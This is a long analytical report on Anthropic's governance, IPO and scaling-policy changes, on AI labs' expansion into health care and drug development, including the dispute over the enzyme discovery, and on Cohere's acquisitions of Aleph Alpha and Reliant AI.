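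The Trust's three directors would still have some influence. The founders cannot remove them, and they could argue their case in every meeting. They could also resign publicly, which would embarrass a listed company that markets itself on safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the publicity that comes with a listing could be as powerful as the rest of the structure. He also said that trustees who disagreed with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

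### Whether anyone can overrule the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" rules that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Critics saw the rules as a way for investors to get rid of the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, mainly complained that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

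The rule has since changed. By late 2025, one route to amendment under the charter required 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the Trust. Shareholders could turn the Trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. loops assumed that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point, must set out how the Trust could be dissolved, and asked the company to release both it and the voting agreement.

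thezvi read the Form S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust under the structure that took effect at the listing. That fits other reports about Class E, the employees' shares. Popular AI describes them as voting on "specified protections", and Business Standard relayed a report that they would act as tie-breakers on some issues. None of these accounts specifies what majority of employees is required, and the trust agreement may provide a separate route. But public investors have at most 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, so they cannot use it to end the Trust without the founders.

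Earlier critics were right that someone could overrule the Trust, but that power has passed from the people they feared to the founders and staff. Employees may be a weak check on the founders. Although many joined Anthropic for its mission, they also own shares, and some could start selling on the first day of trading. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023, when nearly all of them sided with their chief executive against the board.

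Supporters can reasonably argue that founder control itself protects the mission. Without Class F, investors could have bought enough ordinary shares to elect three of the seven directors. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped" to look after its mission, and their five years without a split are some evidence for that. But at the offer price of $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. A founder who kept only a fifth of that would still have about $4 billion that depended on the company's success, whereas the trustees have no financial stake in it. Frazier called reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Anthropic now relies on the character of seven founders as well.

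### The listing and the money

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The investors' guide *Anthropic IPO* gives the offer price as $83, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. In May, private investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). LaCroix's *Thinking About Anthropic’s Governance Structure* calls the listing the largest in history, with SpaceX's second. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, so Anthropic's sale must have raised more, although part of the money went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

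Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 to $16.3 billion in just the first six months of 2026. In the third quarter it was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. thezvi considers that disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames weaker models and OpenAI's strong performance.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting effect. The company had sold investors convertible notes and similar instruments whose value rose with its share price, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss to the company. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.0 billion, a margin of 8%. For the third quarter, thezvi gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which is not directly comparable because adjusted figures leave out some costs.

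Before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The chip maker Broadcom provided $42 billion and Google $30 billion, together about half of the money raised. Both companies profit from Anthropic's demand for computing, and neither needs a vote to influence Anthropic, because it cannot easily train models without such suppliers.

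Anthropic's compute commitments, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, are about six times that cash. Meeting them would take all of its revenue for nearly 12 years at the third quarter's rate, so its plans depend on sales continuing to grow very quickly. With bills this large, Anthropic also loses far more by holding back a model than it would have in 2023.

### Why a safety company wants to make money

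Anthropic has always said that commerce and safety support each other. In 2023 it argued that useful safety research needs frontier models to study, and that commercial success pays for those models. It also argued that a frontier company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices, but only if it is commercially and technically strong enough for them to take it seriously. Anthropic saw no conflict between profit and public benefit in most everyday decisions.

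The first step is persuasive, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and researchers without access to them cannot easily study it. The second step depends on what rivals do. If they copy Anthropic's safety practices, its success makes AI safer, but if they respond mainly by building faster, its success may speed up the race it worries about. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because it implies that almost any commercial gain is also a gain for safety, so it needs to include some point at which the company would accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety.

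Anthropic tells investors that such a point exists. In its filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warns that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that it may also delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Companies include such warnings partly so that shareholders cannot later complain of being misled, so the warnings are better evidence that Anthropic is allowed to lose money for safety than that it will. Two decisions in February 2026 give a better indication of what it will do.

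### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for developing riskier models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The May 2025 version, the last before the revision, set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help with making biological weapons. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place or stop.

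The revised policy of February 2026 no longer contains that general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the strictest measures moved into the second group. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it is ahead of its competitors and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals, with outside review in some cases.

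Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping Anthropic's model training while its competitors carried on would not help anyone. This argument is serious because a pause by one lab out of several might delay dangerous AI very little and would leave the lead to companies that may care less about safety. The older policy was also less absolute than its reputation suggested, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without them.

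But the revision removed the promise most likely to cost Anthropic money. A pause could make a frontier lab lose its position, which is a bigger sacrifice than the staff time a risk report takes. Competitors will nearly always continue, so Kaplan's reasoning would justify Anthropic continuing in almost any situation it is likely to face. The condition about leading the race adds little constraint, because a lab can usually find some measure on which a rival is close behind.

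Anthropic took the same position when it listed. thezvi interprets the Form S-1 to mean that the company will not slow frontier development by itself and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Many safety researchers regard that as one of the most dangerous things a lab could attempt. The revision lends support to the critical essay *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which argues that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

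The Trust had little formal power over the change. Under the policy, revisions needed the board's approval. The board had to consult the trustees first, but they had no veto.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

Within days of revising the policy, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and kept to them after the Pentagon set a deadline and threatened penalties.

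President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label American officials normally reserve for suppliers with links to hostile countries. The contract was small beside Anthropic's revenue, but the label threatened much more, because defence contractors might have had to drop Claude too. Anthropic sued, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation.

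The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, because its managers could not have known in February how customers would react or what a court would decide. The company's growth hardly suffered, with revenue rising from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The refusal may have attracted some customers and recruits, though its effect on sales cannot be separated from that of demand for better models.

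Anthropic dropped a promise that could have made it fall behind the frontier, but kept another at the risk of losing the Pentagon as a customer. This is roughly consistent with its own reasoning, since it regards being at the frontier as the source of its influence and can replace the revenue from a single buyer. Its willingness to refuse the Pentagon is therefore only weak evidence that it would hold back a model while OpenAI or Google released an equivalent one. The dispute also did not test the Trust, because the executives and the trustees were not known to disagree.

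## OpenAI and Anthropic enter health care and drug development

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health care products in January 2026, and Anthropic has since become a small drug developer. One reason is financial, as Anthropic has pursued health care to depend less on coding tools, according to MedCity News (2026). Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, gave Reuters a different reason, saying that the company's mission is to make AI benefit the world and that "by far" the biggest opportunity to do so is in the life sciences (Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*). Medicine serves both purposes, so it is hard to tell from outside which one Anthropic bases its decisions on.

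### What the two companies sell

People were already asking chatbots about their symptoms. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health gives them a separate part of ChatGPT for this, where they can upload their medical records, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Anthropic followed within days with a similar feature that lets paying subscribers in the United States link their records to Claude, which summarises their medical history, explains test results and helps them prepare questions for a doctor. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches Claude for Healthcare With HIPAA-Ready AI Tools*, Anthropic says the feature is opt-in and the company does not train models on health data.

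Hospitals and insurers buy software for paperwork. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare connects Claude to Medicare's coverage rules, standard diagnosis codes and the national register of health care providers, according to Data Phoenix. An insurer's employee can have Claude draft a comparison of a doctor's treatment request with the insurer's coverage rules. R&D World interprets the disclaimers on Anthropic's tools as an admission that the tools are for drafting, not for making decisions. OpenAI sells a competing suite, OpenAI for Healthcare.

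Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also affected its health care business. In March 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to stop using Claude. The department includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and had based its review assistant, Elsa, on Claude.

Anthropic launched two products for drug research, Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 and Claude Science in June 2026. Claude Science is a workbench in which researchers can give Claude long tasks, such as writing code to analyse an experiment or looking for promising drug targets. OpenAI's equivalent is Rosalind, which combines a model for biology and chemistry with a workbench for planning experiments. Pharmaceutical Technology lists Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi among OpenAI's partners, and reports that Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in May to give Claude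 to more than 30,000 employees. Universities and charities also use these tools. The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute use Claude to analyse and annotate data, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026).

Both companies also do their own biology research. Scientific American describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, sent them to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston and used the results to plan the next round. Anthropic had Claude design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that they succeeded against 14 of the targets and bound tightly to at least six. Because the testing was done outside Anthropic,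 this is good evidence that Claude can design binders, but it doesn't show that any of them would make a good medicine.

Anthropic also opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for physical experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the laboratory's focus as fundamental biology, and a spokesperson told Reuters it was not specifically for drug discovery. People do all the bench work, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, and the laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect humans.

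Anthropic announced its drug programme in June, at the launch of Claude Science. It planned to do the early, preclinical work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* gives two reasons: the work fits the company's mission, and first-hand experience will help it build better tools for the industry. R&D World judged that Anthropic was trying to look like a drug developer to the drug companies it wanted as customers. Kauderer-Abrams had not said what would happen to a promising drug once it was ready for trials in people.

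### Buying records, model builders and drug programmes

In 2026, both companies' acquisitions moved from health information towards drug development. OpenAI first bought Torch, whose software gathered a patient's medical records in one place. Having the records together helps a chatbot answer questions about them.

In April Anthropic paid just over $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, a start-up about eight months old with fewer than ten people. The price was more than $40 million per person but only about 0.1% of Anthropic's value, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*. Most of the team had worked in computational biology at the drug maker Genentech. Until then Anthropic had mainly adapted its general models for scientists, whereas Coefficient's staff were building models specifically for biology.

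In October OpenAI agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, which makes AI agents that track drug programmes. According to PYMNTS, if a manufacturing batch fails, the agents work out which trial dates will slip and how the team can respond. The companies did not disclose the price. Orchestra had raised about $20 million by 2025, according to UA.News' *OpenAI acquires biotech startup Orchestra Bio*, which cites TechCrunch.

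OpenAI says a new medicine takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to American approval, The Tribune's *OpenAI acquires drug development platform Orchestra Bio, expands life sciences push* reports. Designing the molecule takes only part of that time, so a lab that wants to shorten the whole process must also help with manufacturing, trial planning and regulatory documents. OpenAI bought software it can offer to companies facing these problems. Anthropic went further and bought a company that was developing drugs.

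### Mithril Medicine

Cody Tranbarger founded Mithril Medicine in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to treat two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles. He was its only full-time employee. Part-time scientific consultants advised him, and 11 outside laboratories made antibodies, measured how they bound to their targets and tested them in cells and mice. Tranbarger used Claude to track the contracts, deliveries and results.

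Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) describes Claude's work during a week the team chose as an example. Claude summarised a 341-page manufacturing report on 113 antibody designs in less than eight minutes. After a team member rejected one of its recommendations, it revised an experimental plan in four minutes to include 89 of the designs. Such work would normally take a project manager days, and a very small company usually can't afford to hire one.

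Claude also made mistakes. The team reviewed six, and at least three had reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One email asked for less material in each tube than the experiment needed, but someone corrected it before the laboratory began filling the tubes. Two errors in production data went unnoticed for more than four days. Human review therefore caught some errors late, which matters because one employee has to check work from 11 laboratories.

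Mithril's main drug is for a disease in which a faulty gene, LAMA2, weakens the links between muscle fibres and the tissue around them. It is a bispecific antibody, which attaches to two different molecules and so can bridge them. Mithril went from this idea to results in mice in under 18 months. At about six weeks old, seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength and triceps force of four mice that received a control solution.

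That is a large effect, but the experiment was weak. The researchers assigned treatment by litter instead of at random, so inherited differences between litters could have affected the result. They also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the control mice and moved the colony in between. Mithril's own technical report recommends repeating the experiment with both groups tested at the same time by researchers who don't know which mice received the drug.

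Anthropic bought Mithril in July, and Tranbarger now leads its drug development. The company aims to choose drug candidates in 2027 and to begin human trials of the LAMA2 treatment in late 2028 and of the other treatment in 2029. Anthropic now at least has a schedule for trials, which partly answers the question R&D World raised in June. Mithril is better evidence that one person can coordinate a drug programme with Claude than that the drug works. It is also only one company, and Anthropic chose it after seeing its results.

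Anthropic announced the purchase, along with results from six partners, on 27 October, the day after it published its Form S-1. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, thinks the timing was telling because the filing listed the potential to discover cures first among AI's benefits. The clearest gain was in paperwork. Enveda, a drug developer, used Claude to review manufacturing records and cut the time from almost 26 hours to just under three. Claude found every problem human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*.

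The design results were more modest. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for Divergence Labs in roughly a month, and a handful looked promising in early tests. BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of potential drugs in ten weeks, and the best bound more than ten times as tightly to their targets. Faster paperwork can help drug companies immediately, but they will have to wait years to learn whether tighter binding leads to better medicines.

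### Whether chatbots give good medical help

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, its own test of health advice. The company recruited 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries to write marking criteria for 5,000 realistic conversations. An answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for a dangerous suggestion. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria, and the score is the share of available points earned. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60%, compared with 32% for its older GPT-4o.

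OpenAI designed HealthBench, supplied the grader and sells the product being tested, but it also released the material so that others could check its results. The larger problem is that the model being tested only writes the next reply in an existing conversation, so HealthBench cannot measure what a worried person would leave out, misunderstand or do afterwards.

OpenAI worked with Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, on a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during visits and warn of possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment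 errors.

The difference in how well patients said they recovered was not statistically significant. The reviewers also judged care from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was. The results are still stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the clinicians were treating real patients.

Members of the public did much worse with chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study that Bean and colleagues at Oxford published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

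Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. These people chose the right level of care, such as a GP or an ambulance, in fewer than 44.2% of cases. Neither result was better than the control group's. People often left out important symptoms and did not always notice or accept the model's correct suggestions.

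In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying the details to get 960 responses. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. No patients took part, so the study did not measure how people would act on the advice.

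The Kenyan clinicians knew which facts mattered and could recognise a bad suggestion, and the tool interrupted them when it detected a problem. The British participants had to work out what information to give the model and which parts of its answer to believe. This difference probably explains more of the gap in results than the choice of model, since both studies included GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released far stronger models, which may also be better at prompting users for missing information. A higher HealthBench score would not show whether they are, so the Oxford experiment needs repeating with current products.

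### Which health rules apply

In the United States, the privacy protection a medical record gets depends on who holds it. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. If a hospital puts patient records into Claude for Healthcare, Anthropic has to protect them under HIPAA as the hospital's contractor. If a patient downloads one of those records and uploads it to ChatGPT Health, HIPAA generally does not protect that copy.

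Other American rules still apply to the patient's copy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule can require an app to tell users if it discloses their health data without their permission. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent for many uses of such data and lets consumers sue.

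In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers health data whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds it. A company needs the person's explicit consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to process it. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain out of the January launch of ChatGPT Health.

Medical device rules depend mainly on a product's intended use. Software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a device in both the United States and Europe, and may need review before sale. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps to keep it outside these rules. This statement matters a great deal, even though a user with chest pain may treat the chatbot's answer as a diagnosis. Regulators can disregard it, however, if the company's marketing contradicts it.

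American law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the reasons for its recommendations themselves. The exemption does not cover advice to patients. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this software and on general wellness products. Europe is stricter with software for clinicians. If a company intends its software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body usually has to assess it first.

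Billing tools and software for laboratory research normally fall outside the device rules on both continents. A drug that Claude helped design needs the same permission for human trials as any other. None of these rules protects a biotech company's unpublished molecules from its software supplier, so the company has to rely on its contract and on trade secret law.

### Customers, data sources and competitors

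Published papers are a poor guide to drug development because companies keep many of their results private, especially the failures. AI labs want those results. According to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from companies in particular industries to build models that outperform people in those fields, but many companies are wary of sharing it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, summarising The Information's reporting, says that Google DeepMind is also courting biotech companies and that Anthropic wants to sell Claude Science to the same companies it asks for data.

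A biotech company has good reason to hesitate before sharing data with an AI lab, because the data might improve a model that its competitors can also use, and the lab might use what it learns to develop its own drugs. Charl van Zyl, who runs the Danish drug maker Lundbeck, does not see AI companies as rivals yet, but said in The Business Times' *AI's billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* that there is "always that risk". Isomorphic Labs designs drugs both for itself and for partners. The chief executive of Novartis sits on Anthropic's board, which may reassure some drug companies and worry others that compete with Novartis.

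Anthropic's choice of neglected diseases reduces the conflict for now, because few of its customers work on them. But Anthropic has no obligation to stay with those diseases. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis, of the investment firm Sofinnova, expects a frontier lab to buy a pharmaceutical company in 2027. Customers who give a lab their data have to consider what it might sell in five years.

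### The dispute over the enzyme

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard such a conflict is to resolve once a scientist suspects a lab. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A row of repeated DNA sequences lies next to the enzyme's gene and resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART but does not know what it does.

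*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found the tandem repeats while reading the DNA directly. Anthropic's scientists then tested the finding in the laboratory.

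A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. In the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, he told Zimmer that they had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published the work, but for the past three years they had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code, draft papers and do other tasks. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. The *Times* reviewed messages and other records that appeared to show Claude had been extensively involved in his research.

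He also pointed to an overlap in the data used. Anthropic's agents had retrieved data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes to check whether viruses use the repeats. Mestre's team had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared the unpublished result with Claude.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first statement does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. A 2021 paper on a virus from American pig farms had already identified the enzyme, but according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), that paper did not describe the repeats or a partner gene beside them. Anthropic considers the repeats and the partner gene Claude's main contribution.

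Mestre called the two findings "essentially the same" in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story from October carried by Scripps News. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He said Claude might have learned from his material during training, or Anthropic's scientists might have guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He thought the second explanation more plausible.

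Anthropic's tests weaken the case for the first explanation. The company gave seven of its models the DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. A capable model can find such patterns unaided, so Claude did not need Mestre's notes to find them. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which makes it more believable that separate groups could reach such a result at about the same time.

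The second explanation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, gave the agents five starting examples and did not publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. The lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Such specialists could have steered the search towards promising places without knowing of Mestre's work. If they did, Claude still noticed the repeats, but the claim that it acted autonomously would be weaker.

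Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts and the full session records. Its denial about training is harder to check because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats of users who allowed it. Scientists therefore have to check their settings and trust what the company says it does.

A similar argument had broken out earlier that month over OpenAI's work on a famous mathematical problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's models while working on the same problem, asked publicly whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to "scoop their customer". OpenAI denied training its models on his conversations.

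Labs can lose scientists' trust without proof of misuse. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes who also relies on Anthropic's tools, told Zimmer that colleagues were now asking whether the company trained its models on their prompts. Mestre, who had started using Claude Science only a month before the announcement, is now ending his projects with Claude and moving to models from other companies that also want to do biology.

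## Cohere and Aleph Alpha: from general models to business and sector products

Cohere of Toronto and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg both began in 2019 as developers of large language models, and neither could match the frontier labs' spending. Before its latest funding round, Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion in total, less than OpenAI now burns in a month. Both companies turned to governments and businesses that want to keep control of the AI they use. In April 2026, Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha.

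### Aleph Alpha's retreat from general models

Many Germans once saw Aleph Alpha as their country's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million from backers including the software company SAP, the investment arm of the engineering company Bosch, and the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets. Only part of the total was equity, meaning money paid for shares. The rest consisted of research, business and licensing commitments, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha shortly after the German startup ousted its original founder*, which does not say how much was equity. A lab can spend equity on training a model, whereas a commitment to buy its services usually brings in money only once the lab has something to deliver.

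The Logic reports that Aleph Alpha announced no further outside financing after that round. Revenue from customers did not cover the research either. Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* puts the company's revenue for 2023, the latest year with public accounts, at less than €1 million.

In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing on general models. It rebuilt its business around PhariaAI, software that helps governments and companies put AI to use and that can run other developers' models. Jonas Andrulis, its founder and chief executive, argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. That was probably true of Aleph Alpha, but it was too sweeping a claim about Europe. Its French rival Mistral went on developing models and in September 2026 raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. (Investors'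 willingness to pay for a European model does not yet show that customers will.)

The Schwarz Group, which held about a fifth of Aleph Alpha, was gaining influence over its strategy and appointments. In August 2025 Reto Spoerri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as co-chief executive. By October Andrulis was no longer chief executive, and he left the company in 2026. The Decoder says he was ousted, while Marchandon writes only that he relinquished the post.

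Aleph Alpha still trains models, but for narrower uses. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry, according to the dpa-AFX report *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

### The terms of the takeover

The companies describe the deal as a merger, but the German news agency dpa considers it in effect a takeover (*Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, NewsBreak), and the terms support that. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. When the deal closes, Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's leaders, will become chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha co-founder, will become chief research officer.

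Cohere did not disclose the price. CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* cites a report in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Cohere's shareholders would own about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, the 10% stake would be worth about $2 billion. The Decoder, citing CNBC, instead gives an exchange ratio of one Cohere share for every nine Aleph Alpha shares. The two reports agree only if both companies had the same number of shares, which is unlikely, so one may be a garbled version of the other.

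Two billion dollars is a lot for a company with so little revenue, but Cohere was also buying access to the German state through Aleph Alpha's contracts with the federal digital ministry and the government of Baden-Württemberg. A person familiar with the plans called these contracts a major draw.

The deal also brought in money from the Schwarz Group, which Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) describes as a commitment of €500 million in "structured financing". That term usually means something more complicated than buying ordinary shares. Cohere will offer its systems on STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's cloud service, and Schwarz is spending between €11 billion and €13 billion on a German data centre campus that will need customers. Schwarz is also a customer of Aleph Alpha, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*.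 Like Google and Amazon with Anthropic, Schwarz may get back some of what it invests as payment for computing.

The takeover had not closed by mid-November. The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September and expected to close the deal by the end of the year, once regulators approved. On 13 November BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) described the takeover as "in the final stages of completion".

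### Cohere's smaller models

Cohere's founders, including Aidan Gomez, now its chief executive, had been researchers at Google. The company chose to build smaller models and adapt them for particular businesses. A smaller model is cheaper to train and run, and it can fit on a customer's own computers. A bank or ministry can then use it without sending documents to an outside company, and can even run it on machines with no internet connection. Cohere also avoids the cost of serving hundreds of millions of users who don't pay.

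Cohere's business is growing quickly from a small base. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year, was $240 million in 2025. In announcing its latest funding round in October 2026, Cohere (2026) reported that this measure had risen 165% in a year and that the company had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is still likely to be more than 50 times Cohere's.

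Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion) in that round, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. It now talks of training "frontier-level enterprise models". The full amount is less than a sixth of what OpenAI planned to spend on training models in 2026, and Cohere also has to pay for data centres and product development. Cohere could plausibly match the best models on chosen business tasks, but it will not have enough money to train a general model that rivals OpenAI's.

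### Reliant AI and the move into medicine

In May 2026 Cohere bought Reliant AI, a start-up with offices in Montreal and Berlin whose leaders had worked at Google DeepMind. BetaKit's *Cohere acquires second company with German ties in Reliant AI* reports that all of Reliant's more than 30 employees would join Cohere, which did not disclose the price. Reliant had announced its launch in August 2024 with $13.5 million in funding. Its first product, Reliant Tabular, helps analysts at drug companies find evidence for their decisions. It automates surveys of drugs in development and systematic reviews, which are structured searches of all the studies on a question.

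Cohere also gained Reliant's biomedical datasets and its relationships with customers such as GSK, Ipsen and Kyowa Kirin. It is combining these with North, its platform for AI agents, to make North for Pharma, a version for research, clinical development and scientific analysis. Reliant's chief executive, Karl Moritz Hermann, took charge of Cohere's products for particular sectors, and Reliant's chief scientist, Marc Bellemare, became Cohere's vice president of modelling. Cohere did something similar in cybersecurity, buying Aisle, a Czech company with a team of 50.

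This is a sensible way for a lab of Cohere's size to enter medicine, because Reliant brought drug companies that already used its software, and reviewing evidence does not require a laboratory or a clinical trial. The benefit to patients is less clear. Cohere says Reliant's platform dramatically shortens the time a treatment takes to reach the market, but faster reviews do not affect most of the 10 to 15 years of drug development.

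Cohere's better argument is confidentiality. Many drug companies are wary of sharing unpublished results with AI labs, and if Cohere's software runs on a drug company's own computers, those results need not leave the company. The customer still has to check that its contract and the installation keep the results in-house.

### What happened to Cohere Labs

Cohere set up a nonprofit research lab, Cohere For AI, in 2022 under Sara Hooker, who had come from Google Brain. The lab published its work and collaborated with volunteers around the world. Its best-known project, Aya, produced a model covering 101 languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. Cohere renamed the lab Cohere Labs in 2025, and Hooker left later that year. Joëlle Pineau, who had led Meta's AI research, joined Cohere as chief AI officer.

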